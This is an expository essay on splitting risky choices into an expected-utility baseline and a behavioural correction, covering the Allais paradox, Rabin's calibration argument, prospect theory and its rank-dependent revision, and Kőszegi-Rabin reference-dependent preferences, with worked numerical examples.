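# Splitting human choices into a rational baseline and a behavioural correction: prospect theory and its critics

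## Expected utility as the baseline, and what a correction is

Behavioural economists, who study how people actually make economic choices, often split a choice into two parts. The rational baseline is what a rational person would have chosen, according to standard theory, and the behavioural correction is the systematic difference between that and what the person did choose. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of the correction for choices under risk. Economists now use the same split to predict new choices and to judge whether a tax or subsidy leaves people better off. Critics doubt that ordinary data can determine the two parts, and some doubt that the parts correspond to anything in how people decide.

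Nobody can measure a departure before settling what it is a departure from. In the study of risk, the usual answer is expected utility.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities. For example, a ticket might offer a 10% chance of $25 and a 90% chance of nothing. Its expected value, the average payoff over many plays, is 0.10 × $25 = $2.50. A person's certainty equivalent for the ticket is the sure amount they value exactly as much as the ticket. If Ann would swap the ticket for $4 but no less, her certainty equivalent is $4. A person is risk averse about this lottery if their certainty equivalent is below $2.50, and risk seeking if it is above $2.50.

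Expected value is a rather harsh standard of rationality, since there is nothing obviously foolish in refusing to stake one's savings on a coin toss at fair odds. Expected utility is more lenient. It replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a number for how much the payoff matters to the person, and then takes the average:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

The ticket's expected utility is 0.10·u($25) + 0.90·u($0), and its certainty equivalent is the sure amount with the same utility. If u is concave, each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before, so the certainty equivalent cannot exceed the expected value. In expected utility, all risk aversion comes from this curvature.

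The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated axioms for the expected utility rule in 1947. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives a compact later version with three conditions: the person can rank all lotteries without going in circles, her ranking is continuous (a technical condition), and her ranking satisfies independence. Her preferences meet all three conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

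Independence does most of the work. Formally, for any lotteries p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r.

Under independence, mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, should not change which one a person prefers. Suppose Ann prefers a ticket with a 10% chance of $25 to a sure $3. Now someone tosses a coin first, and on tails she gets nothing whichever option she picked. She is choosing between a 5% chance of $25 and a 50% chance of $3, and she must still prefer the chance of $25, because what happens on tails is the same either way.

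### How people break independence

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the famous counterexample in 1952. It consists of two choices, here in millions of francs.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10; 100 with probability 0.89; nothing with probability 0.01 |
| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11; nothing with probability 0.89 | 500 with probability 0.10; nothing with probability 0.90 |

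Many people take the safer option first and the riskier one second. No utility function allows this. Preferring the safer option in the first choice means u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0), and taking 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice gives, after a similar subtraction of 0.89·u(0), exactly the opposite inequality.

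Mongin rewrites the options in two stages to attribute Allais's choices to a violation of independence. Let l be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In both of Allais's choices, the person has an 11% chance of getting what she picked, either 100 for sure or l. In the other 89% of cases, she gets 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second, regardless of what she picked. Under independence, those cases should not affect her choice. The rewriting also assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery like a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, so a person could make Allais's choices by violating that assumption instead.

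Mongin argues, from a study of the 1952 Paris conference where the debate took place, that Allais had the "rational man" in mind and thought prudent people could sensibly choose this way. Allais did not offer the example as evidence of human error. If Allais was right about prudent people, a baseline that obeys independence is the wrong one.

How often people make these choices depends a great deal on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the paradox fragile. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, with hypothetical prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, 59% of 75 people made Allais's pair of choices and nobody made the opposite pair, which would also violate expected utility. But when Huck and Müller used small prizes in the laboratory, only 4 of 79 participants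 violated expected utility in either direction with hypothetical money, and 6 of 74 with real money. Blavatskyy and colleagues also note that violations largely disappear when experimenters present the options in stages, so that people can see that the 89% part is the same in both options.

The direction of the violation can also change. In Allais's first choice, moving from the safer to the riskier option shifts 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. In experiments that split the shifted probability evenly between the top and bottom outcomes, the opposite violation tends to be more common. Any correction meant to explain Allais's choices therefore has to account for this reversal as well.

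A second example from Allais, the common ratio effect, has become just as contested. In this effect, people switch from the safer to the riskier option when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor, as they did when the coin toss was added to Ann's choice. McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues compared how people valued the lotteries, rather than which ones they chose, and found no systematic evidence for the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that such valuation tests are biased. Using a stricter test on existing choice data, they find the effect still highly prevalent.

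### What a correction is, and when it means something

Write V(L) for the value that a person puts on a lottery L, and B(L) for the value under the rational baseline. The behavioural correction is the difference, C(L) = V(L) − B(L), and so

V(L) = B(L) + [V(L) − B(L)].

Any person's valuation of any lottery can be written as a baseline plus a correction, and this holds for any baseline, even an absurd one. Suppose someone proposes that a rational person values all lotteries at $7. If Ann values a lottery at $4, her valuation is $7 plus a correction of −$3. The exact fit is no evidence for the $7 theory, because the correction was calculated by subtracting $7 from $4.

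If the correction can be anything, the split fits any answer, so we can test it only by restricting the correction before seeing the answers. Suppose the baseline is expected value and, for any chance p strictly between 0 and 1, the correction is k × (½ − p) × the prize, with the same k for every lottery. Ann's $4 for the ticket is $1.50 above expected value, so k must be 0.15. The rule then predicts that she will answer $12.50 for a 50% chance of $25 and $21 for a 90% chance, which is $1.50 below expected value. If she answers $23 for the 90% chance, the rule is wrong about her.

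The made-up rule is additive in the literal sense. Its correction is a separate term, and setting k to zero leaves the baseline exactly as it was. Prospect theory has a different build, with its parameters inside the formula for expected utility. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, write out the version for a bet with a gain x at probability p and otherwise a loss y:

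V = w⁺(p)·u(x) + λ·w⁻(1−p)·u(y)

The functions w⁺ and w⁻ turn stated probabilities into decision weights, and λ scales up losses. With λ = 1 and undistorted probabilities, the formula shrinks to p·u(x) + (1−p)·u(y), which is an expected utility. So the model contains the baseline as a special case, which is a weaker property than adding something to it. One can still subtract, of course:

C = [w⁺(p) − p]·u(x) + [λ·w⁻(1−p) − (1−p)]·u(y)

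The correction still contains the baseline's utility function u, so revising u changes the correction too. λ appears only multiplied by w⁻, so we can't tell from this one bet whether a person dreads losses or exaggerates their probability.

The additive form and the nested form can coincide in simple cases. For example, the made-up rule can be rearranged to value the ticket at $25 × (0.85p + 0.075), which is a distorted probability times a prize, with no added term. The choice of units for the addition matters more than the choice of form. Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so corrections are easier to compare when researchers express them in money, as differences between certainty equivalents. A term that is additive in utility is generally not additive in dollars unless u is a straight line.

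### Choosing the baseline

Expected value is the simplest baseline, and for the ticket it gives $2.50.

Expected utility over wealth applies u to a person's total wealth after the lottery. For a person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice, the ticket is worth about a third of a cent less than $2.50.

Expected utility over income applies u to the payoff alone, whatever the person already owns. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, use a function that equals y^0.9 for a payoff y of $1 or more and 0.9y + 0.1 for smaller payoffs. With this function, the ticket has an expected utility of about 1.90 and a certainty equivalent of $2.04.

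A researcher can also use the choices of well-informed people as the standard instead of a formula, assuming that everyone else would want the same if they knew as much. Suppose well-informed people value the ticket at $3.

| Baseline | Value of the ticket | Correction if the answer is $4.00 | Correction if the answer is $2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $2.50 | +$1.50 | −$0.25 |
| Expected utility over wealth | $2.50 | +$1.50 | −$0.25 |
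| Expected utility over income | $2.04 | +$1.96 | +$0.21 |
| Well-informed people | $3.00 | +$1.00 | −$0.75 |

In the last column, even the sign of the correction depends on the baseline. A person who answers $2.25 is slightly too cautious if the baseline is expected value, but slightly too bold if it is this utility of income.

The first two rows agree to the cent because, for stakes this small, expected utility over wealth is practically the same as expected value. This is true of the logarithm and of any other utility function that doesn't curve implausibly sharply.

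### Rabin's calibration result

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows how absurdly fast marginal utility would have to fall to explain why people refuse small bets. Many people would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11. Suppose Ann would refuse it at every level of wealth, and that she maximises expected utility with a concave function U of total wealth. Then she must also refuse any 50-50 bet in which she could lose $100, however large the possible gain.

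The proof needs little more than a geometric series. If Ann refuses the small bet at wealth W, the $11 she might win adds no more utility than the $10 she might lose would take away:

U(W+11) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W−10)

We can divide her wealth into $11 blocks, with W on the boundary between two of them. The inequality implies that the block just above W is worth no more to her than the top $10 of the block just below. Because her utility is concave, the lowest dollar in a block is worth at least as much to her as any other dollar in it, so the top $10 are worth at most 10/11 of the whole block. The block above W is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the block below.

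Since Ann refuses the bet at every wealth level, each block is worth at most 10/11 of the one below it, and therefore at least 11/10 of the one above it.

Count the block just below W as 1 unit of utility. Then everything she could possibly win, added up without end, is worth at most

10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10.

Losing eight blocks costs her at least

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷ ≈ 11.4.

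Eight blocks come to $88, so a loss of $88 outweighs any gain, and so does a loss of $100. Ann must therefore turn down a coin toss in which she either loses $100 or wins $1 billion.

Rabin also expresses this decline in single dollars. A dollar $220 above her present wealth can be worth at most 3/20 as much to her as a dollar just below her present wealth, and a dollar $880 above can be worth at most 1/2,000 as much. At larger stakes, someone who always refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for any gain, and someone who always refuses to risk $1,000 to gain $1,050 must refuse to risk $20,000 for any gain.

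The words "every level of wealth" are open to objection, because nobody knows how Ann would bet if she were a millionaire. Rabin has a version that assumes less. Suppose a person refuses to risk losing $100 to win $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000, and above that level we know only that her utility is not convex (extra dollars never start to matter more). Starting from $340,000, she will still refuse to risk losing $4,000 to win $635,670.

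This matters for laboratory work, where the stakes are often $10 or $20. If utility is over wealth, expected utility theory predicts near-indifference to risk at those stakes. Earlier researchers had found that expected utility fits such choices better than expected value does, but Rabin counts this against the theory, because the better fit comes from curvature that should be nearly absent at such small stakes.

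### Wealth or income

Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, took the calibration result as a reason to look beyond expected utility altogether. Cox and Sadiraj reply that the proof doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The axioms don't specify what the prizes are, so they can be either final wealth or income, meaning the gains and losses from the bet alone.

The switch to income blocks the proof at its second step. Refusing the small bet now means u(11) − u(0) ≤ u(0) − u(−10), which doesn't depend on wealth, W. Refusing at every wealth level therefore implies nothing more than refusing at one, and the proof can't move from one block of wealth to the next. The function that Cox and Sadiraj use shows that a person can refuse small bets and still accept a large one. With it, she turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 however rich she is, because she wants a possible gain of at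 least $149. Yet she accepts a possible loss of $1,680 against a gain of $3,412. For the original $10 loss she needs a gain of about $11.63, so she refuses $11 as well.

Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, agrees that nothing in the axioms concerns wealth, but he points out a problem with this escape. Imagine a person with nothing who prefers a 50-50 chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000, since $10 either way hardly seems to matter. Now suppose she faces the same lottery in two stages. She first receives $1,000, and then gets a last chance to decline a bet that loses $10 or gains $11. If she refuses that bet at a wealth of $1,000, she wants to undo her earlier choice. The theory then needs a further assumption about which of the two preferences she acts on, whereas utility over final wealth avoids this problem.

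In a second argument, Cox and Sadiraj apply the calibration to Rabin's preferred alternative. Suppose someone prefers a sure amount x to an even chance of x − 75 or x + 110, for every x above 75. With the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, prospect theory then implies that she prefers a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large. Every payoff is a gain, so appealing to loss aversion does not avoid this implication. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people really have the assumed preferences, so the argument is only conditional. Still, Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, find similar results for many other theories, so the problem is not unique to expected utility.

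Andersen, Cox and colleagues, in *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk*, set out the dispute as assumptions that cannot all be true of a sensible person: she maximises expected utility and is risk averse, she adds the prizes to her wealth, and she turns down small favourable bets over a wide range of wealth. Rabin drops expected utility, while Cox and Sadiraj drop the assumption that she adds prizes to her wealth. Logic alone does not settle which to drop, so Andersen and colleagues matched the lottery choices of people in Denmark with official records of their wealth. On average, the participants behaved as if they added almost none of their wealth to the prizes. When the researchers estimated each person separately, 77% acted as if their wealth was under 10 kroner, and nobody added it in full. The records leave out some things a theorist would want to include, such as future earning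 power, but it is hard to see how including them could show that people add all their wealth to the prizes.

Bleichrodt and colleagues offered 77 students in Rotterdam a 50-50 bet to lose €10 or gain €11, and 88% refused. They then offered each student one gamble in two wordings, with the odds adjusted for how that student weighted probabilities (on average the odds stayed close to even). In the first wording, the student received €11 and could then accept or refuse a gamble to lose €10 or gain €11. In the second, she received €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a gamble for €0 or €21. Both wordings lead to the same final amounts, €11 for playing safe and €1 or €22 for gambling, but 78% played safe in the first and 62% in the second. If utility depended only on final wealth, there should be no gap. The gap is modest for a sample this small (p = 0.04), and most students played safe even when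 the gamble was worded without a loss, so the result is stronger evidence against utility over final wealth than for loss aversion as the whole explanation.

Rabin's proof rules out expected utility over wealth as a description of how people treat small bets, but Cox and Sadiraj are right that it leaves the independence axiom untouched. Their alternative, utility of income, creates a problem for anyone who wants to separate a baseline from a correction. Bleichrodt and colleagues observe that it is a form of reference dependence, since it values gains and losses from where a person stands and not the wealth she ends up with. Under expected value, the bet to lose $10 or gain $11 is worth 50 cents, so explaining a refusal requires a correction of at least that size. Under Cox and Sadiraj's utility of income, the bet is worth about minus 25 cents, so a refusal requires no correction.

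## Prospect theory as the correction

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) treated expected utility as the standard for rational choice and set out to describe what people do instead. Their evidence came from questionnaires in which students and university staff in Israel chose between pairs of lotteries with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. A typical family there earned about 3,000 pounds a month at the time. Students and staff in Stockholm and Michigan also answered some of the questions, with essentially the same results.

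### The choices behind the theory

Between 66 and 95 people answered each question below. Some of the questions involve gains, and the others involve losses of the same amounts.

| Riskier option | Safer option | Chose the riskier option (gains) | Chose the riskier option (losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,000 for certain | 20% | 92% |
| 4,000 with probability 0.20 | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 65% | 42% |
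| 6,000 with probability 0.45 | 3,000 with probability 0.90 | 14% | 92% |
| 6,000 with probability 0.001 | 3,000 with probability 0.002 | 73% | 30% |
| 5,000 with probability 0.001 | 5 for certain | 72% | 17% |

The top two rows show the common ratio effect. In both, the chance of the larger prize is four fifths of the chance of the smaller one, yet most people took the sure 3,000 in one and the larger prize in the other. The third and fourth rows repeat the pattern with a ratio of one half.

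With losses, the majority choice flips in every row. Kahneman and Tversky use this to rule out the simple explanation that people like certainty and dislike variable outcomes. Given a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, even though its average loss was larger.

Another pair of questions presented the same final amounts as gains to one group and as losses to another. The first group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. The second imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Counting the initial amount, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the sure amount, but in the second only 31% did. This 53-point gap is much larger than the 16 points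 in Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, where the losing version of the gamble also offered a gain.

### Editing, then evaluating

The 1979 theory divides a choice into two stages. In the first, editing, a person simplifies the options. She codes each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, usually what she has now. She merges equal prizes, so that two separate 25% chances of 200 become a 50% chance of 200. She sets aside any amount she is sure to get, rounds numbers, and ignores whatever the options have in common.

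Cancelling can change a choice. Kahneman and Tversky described a game that ends with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise leads to a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. People had to choose before the game began, so their overall chances were the same as in the second row of the table. But 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000, as if they had ignored the first stage.

The order of these operations also matters, and the theory doesn't specify it. Suppose one lottery offers a 20% chance of 500 and a 49% chance of 101, and another offers a 15% chance of 500 and a 51% chance of 99. A person who first rounds the second part of each lottery to a 50% chance of 100 will think the first lottery is plainly better, while someone who doesn't round still has to compare the two. Kahneman and Tversky therefore kept to problems where the edited form was not in doubt. Without such a limit,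 a theorist could explain almost any choice after the fact by picking the right edits.

In the second stage, the person evaluates what is left. For a lottery that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the formula is

V = π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y).

The value function v measures how much a gain or loss matters, with v(0) = 0. The decision weight π(p) measures how much a probability p counts in the choice. It is not a belief about how likely the outcome is, so a person who knows that a coin is fair can still give heads a weight below one half.

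If the person is certain to gain at least y and might gain a larger amount x, a different formula applies:

V = v(y) + π(p)·[v(x) − v(y)].

She counts the sure part in full and weights only the extra. The same formula holds for losses.

Kahneman and Tversky inferred the shapes of the two functions from people's choices. For example, 82% of 68 people preferred a lottery with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000 to one with a 25% chance of 6,000. The weight π(0.25) multiplies every term, so it cancels and leaves v(6,000) < v(4,000) + v(2,000), as expected if each further pound of gain matters less. When the same amounts were losses, 70% chose the other way, so each further pound of loss seems to matter less too. The value function v is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses. It is also steeper for losses, since most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the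 same amount.

The preference in the last row of the table, for a 0.1% chance of 5,000 over a sure 5, means that π(0.001) > v(5)/v(5,000). If v is concave for gains, that ratio is at least 0.001, so people give this small chance more weight than its probability.

The top two rows say something about the rest of the scale. The majority choices require

π(0.80) < v(3,000)/v(4,000) < π(0.20)/π(0.25).

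If decision weights equalled probabilities, both ends of the inequality would be 0.8 and nothing could lie between them. So going from 25% to 20% must reduce the weight by a smaller proportion than going from certainty to 80%. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that π is rather flat in the middle and changes abruptly near 0 and 1. From their version of Allais's example, they also inferred that π(0.66) + π(0.34) is less than 1.

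### How the 1979 weights favour a worse lottery

Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered balls. Ticket A pays $25 on balls 1 to 20. Ticket B pays $25 on balls 1 to 10 and $24 on balls 11 to 20. A dominates B, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better.

The 1979 paper contains no numerical weights, but we can use the 1992 estimates, which give a 10% chance a weight of 0.186 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.261. Ticket A is then worth 0.261·v(25). Ticket B is worth 0.186·v(25) + 0.186·v(24), or about 0.366·v(25). With the 1992 value function, the certainty equivalents are $5.43 for A and $7.98 for B. The worse ticket, B, gets the higher value because two 10% chances together have more weight than one 20% chance.

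Kahneman and Tversky knew about this problem and showed that it affects any weighting function that isn't essentially a straight line. When two prizes are almost equal, shifting a percentage point of probability from one to the other should hardly matter. This holds only if a percentage point carries the same weight wherever it falls on the scale.

They dealt with such cases by assuming that, during editing, people notice that B is worse than A and discard it. But suppose Ann has the weights above and can also choose a sure $6.50. She prefers B to the $6.50 and the $6.50 to A, yet she prefers A to B when she sees them side by side, so her preferences are circular. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their theory allows indirect violations of this kind.

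With more prizes, the results become absurd. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, considers a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes between 1.00001 and 1.00099, each with a 1% chance, and a 1% chance of nothing. Because the prizes differ, the rule for merging equal prizes does not apply. Each prize gets a weight of about 0.055, so the weights add up to about 5.5. The certainty equivalent is 6.9, almost seven times the largest prize.

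### Weighting by rank

The Australian economist John Quiggin found a way to fix the flaw. He was still an unknown master's student when he noticed the same flaw in a model by another economist, Jagdish Handa, according to *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025). He published his alternative, which economists now call rank-dependent utility, in *A theory of anticipated utility* (Quiggin, 1982). *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) later corrected the theory's axioms with a minor change.

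The idea is to transform the chance of doing at least as well as some prize, and not the chance of each prize on its own. The decision weight of a prize is then a difference:

weight of x = w(chance of x or better) − w(chance of better than x).

For ticket B, the $25 prize gets a weight of w(0.10) = 0.186, and the $24 prize gets w(0.20) − w(0.10), which is about 0.074. The two weights add up to 0.261, the same as the weight on ticket A's single prize. B is now worth $5.37, a little less than A's $5.43.

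We can see why this always works by regrouping the terms:

V(A) = w(0.20)·v(24) + w(0.20)·[v(25) − v(24)]

V(B) = w(0.20)·v(24) + w(0.10)·[v(25) − v(24)]

Each step up in value is multiplied by the weighted chance of getting at least that much. Improving a lottery can raise some of these chances but never lowers one, and the weighting function w is increasing, so the total can't fall.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built this idea into their own theory and called the result cumulative prospect theory. They point out that the 1979 formula for lotteries with a guaranteed gain or loss already had the rank-dependent form. The new version ranks gains from the best downwards and losses from the worst upwards, with a separate weighting function for each. The decision weights of a lottery that mixes gains and losses need not add up to 1. Wakker recalls writing down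 the same formula in the late 1980s and throwing it away because he wrongly thought such weights must violate dominance.

Cumulative weights solve the logical problem, but people might not weight outcomes by rank. In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) found no evidence that people do, but Wakker disputes their tests.

### The 1992 formulas and estimates

Tversky and Kahneman used a power function for value:

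v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The 2.25 is λ, the coefficient of loss aversion. Their weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 1, the function returns p itself. Lower values within this range mean less likelihood sensitivity, so that valuations respond less to changes in probability over most of the scale.

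The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer showed a lottery next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second list of seven then narrowed the range, and Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest amount refused as the certainty equivalent. They used this procedure for 28 lotteries over gains and 28 over losses, and added eight problems that mostly involved both gains and losses. They fitted the formulas to each student's answers and reported the medians, so the estimates may not describe any single student.

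The answers were noisy. When the same lottery came up in another session, the correlation between the two sets of certainty equivalents averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that fitting a particular formula tests that formula along with the theory. They put more weight on the general pattern of the answers than on the parameters.

Four of the mixed problems show the effect of λ. The students said how much they would need to be able to win, at even odds, to accept a possible loss. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, or roughly twice the loss. This ratio differs from λ = 2.25 because λ multiplies value, not dollars, and the ratio also depends on the probability weights and the curvature of the value function. With all the published median parameters, the formula predicts that a person would need about $274 to risk $100,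 well above the students' median answer of $202.

The 1992 estimates do better with the 1979 choices. For the theory to explain the top two rows of the earlier table, π(0.80) must be smaller than v(3,000)/v(4,000), which must be smaller than π(0.20)/π(0.25). The estimates put these three quantities at 0.61, 0.78 and 0.90.

### The fourfold pattern

For a lottery with a single prize x, the certainty equivalent c satisfies c^0.88 = w(p)·x^0.88, and therefore

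c = x·w(p)^(1/0.88).

With a gain, the person is risk seeking when w(p) > p^0.88. The weight must exceed p by enough to offset the curvature of v. A 30% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.318, but 0.30^0.88 is 0.347, so the person is still risk averse. With these estimates, she switches from risk seeking to risk aversion as the probability rises past about 24%.

The formula for the size of c is the same for losses, except that w uses 0.69, because λ multiplies both sides and cancels. But a person who treats a lottery as equivalent to a sure loss larger than its expected loss is risk averse rather than risk seeking, so the pattern is reversed. The results for a prize or loss of $25 are as follows.

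| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | $3.70, against an expected value of $2.50: risk seeking | $16.99, against $22.50: risk averse |
| Losing $25 | −$3.34, against −$2.50: risk averse | −$18.71, against −$22.50: risk seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern. It accounts for people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain if all risk aversion comes from a concave utility function. Loss aversion plays no part in the pattern, since λ has dropped out.

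The students' answers fit the pattern well. For gains, they were risk seeking in 78% of their choices at probabilities of 10% or less, and risk averse in 88% at probabilities of 50% or more. For losses, they were risk averse in 80% of the low-probability choices and risk seeking in 87% of the high-probability ones. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. The exact amounts fit the formula less closely. The median student valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9 and a 90% chance at $37, while the formula gives $7.41 and $33.97.

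These payoffs were all hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman cite a real-money experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at these stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value on average. But the students showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the method, which had students name selling prices, because people tend to ask for more when selling than their choices would imply. The real-money evidence is therefore strong for risk seeking when a gain is unlikely, but weaker for risk aversion when a gain is likely.

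### Splitting $1.20 between weighting and curvature

A person with the 1992 parameters values a 10% chance of $25 at about $3.70. If the baseline is the expected value, $2.50, the behavioural correction is +$1.20. The correction comes from replacing p with w(p) and x with x^0.88 in the formula for expected value. It seems natural to ask how much each replacement contributes.

If the value function v is linear, the ticket is worth 0.1863 × $25, or about $4.66, so weighting alone adds $2.16. Including the curvature of v lowers the ticket's value to $3.70.

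If the order is reversed and curvature is applied first, with undistorted probabilities, the ticket is worth $25 × 0.10^(1/0.88), or about $1.83. Adding the weighting raises this to $3.70, so in this order weighting adds $1.88.

| Order | Baseline | After one change | After both | Due to weighting | Due to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, then curvature | $2.500 | $4.658 | $3.704 | +$2.158 | −$0.954 |
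| Curvature, then weighting | $2.500 | $1.826 | $3.704 | +$1.878 | −$0.674 |

The two answers differ by 28 cents, almost a quarter of the whole correction. The same problem arises for the 90% chance of $25, where the correction is about −$5.51 and weighting accounts for −$4.71 of it in one order and −$5.19 in the other. Averaging the two orders, which for the 10% ticket would give weighting +$2.02 and curvature −$0.81, is a convention for dividing the total. The person's choices give no reason to prefer it to either order.

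Choosing the order amounts to choosing a baseline. The ticket is worth $1.83 under expected utility over income, with u(x) = x^0.88. If a researcher accepts that value as rational, the correction is +$1.88, all of it from probability weighting. The correction is +$1.20 if the standard is expected value, but the researcher must then decide how to treat the curvature.

The $3.70 valuation of the ticket doesn't even establish that the value function is curved. Wakker points out that for lotteries with one prize, raising both the weight and the value to the same power leaves every choice unchanged. A person with a straight-line value function and the weights w(p)^(1/0.88) would also value the ticket at $3.70, and would agree with the first person about every other one-prize gain. For her, weighting accounts for the whole +$1.20. To tell the two people apart, a researcher needs lotteries with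 at least two prizes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise $50. Tversky and Kahneman included some of these.

In prospect theory, decision weights multiply values, so the effect of one depends on the other. If the correction were a sum of separate terms, one for weighting and one for curvature, each would contribute the same amount whichever was added first. Kahneman and Tversky describe their equations as keeping the general form of expected utility, with changes of wealth in place of final wealth and decision weights in place of probabilities. The equations replace parts of the baseline formula rather than calculating a rational value and then adjusting it. Economists who want to keep the baseline intact and add the departure as a separate term need a different kind of model, such as one that adds gain-loss utility to ordinary utility.

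## Adding gains and losses to ordinary utility

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, leave the ordinary utility function as it is and add a second term:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what a person gets and r is her reference point. The first term, m, is consumption utility, the satisfaction from the outcome itself, as in standard economics. The second term is gain-loss utility, which depends on how far the outcome falls above or below the reference point. In the simplest version, a gain worth z adds ηz and a loss worth z subtracts ηλz, so η sets how much gains and losses matter and λ is loss aversion. The person compares outcomes with the reference point separately for each kind of good, so buying shoes can be both a gain of shoes and a loss of money.

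This correction is added to m, so setting η to zero leaves only m. Setting λ to 1 also restores the baseline choices, because the second term then magnifies the differences in m between options without changing their ranking.

The λ in this model is not directly comparable to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, because prospect theory has no separate consumption term. In this model, a gain has a total weight of 1 + η and a loss has a total weight of 1 + ηλ. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a loss therefore weighs only 1.5 times as much as an equal gain. With the same η, a ratio of 2.25 would require λ = 3.5.

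### Expectations as reference points

Kőszegi and Rabin take the reference point to be what a person recently expected to get, rather than what she has now. On this view, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 has suffered a loss, even if she is richer than before. Expectations can also be uncertain. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and gets $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100. The model averages the two, weighted by how likely she thought each amount was.

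What a person expects depends on what she plans to do, and what she wants to do depends on what she expects. Kőszegi and Rabin deal with this circularity by considering only plans she would carry out once she expected to, which they call personal equilibria. If there are several, the preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest expected utility beforehand.

Suppose Ann values a pair of shoes at $60, with η = 1 and λ = 2, and she has long known that the price is $75. If she expected to go without, buying gives her −15 (shoes worth $60 minus the $75 price) + 60 (the gain of shoes) − 150 (the loss of money) = −105. Not buying gives 0, so she keeps to her plan. If she expected to buy, buying gives −15, with no gains or losses relative to her expectations. Going without gives −120 (the loss of shoes) + 75 (the gain of money) = −45, so she buys as planned. Both plans are therefore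 personal equilibria. Going without is the preferred one because 0 is better than −15, and a standard consumer would also go without.

Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, with the simple gain-loss term used here, a person who faces no uncertainty always maximises consumption utility in her preferred personal equilibrium, just as she would in the baseline. The correction affects her choices only when something is uncertain or when she is stuck in a worse plan.

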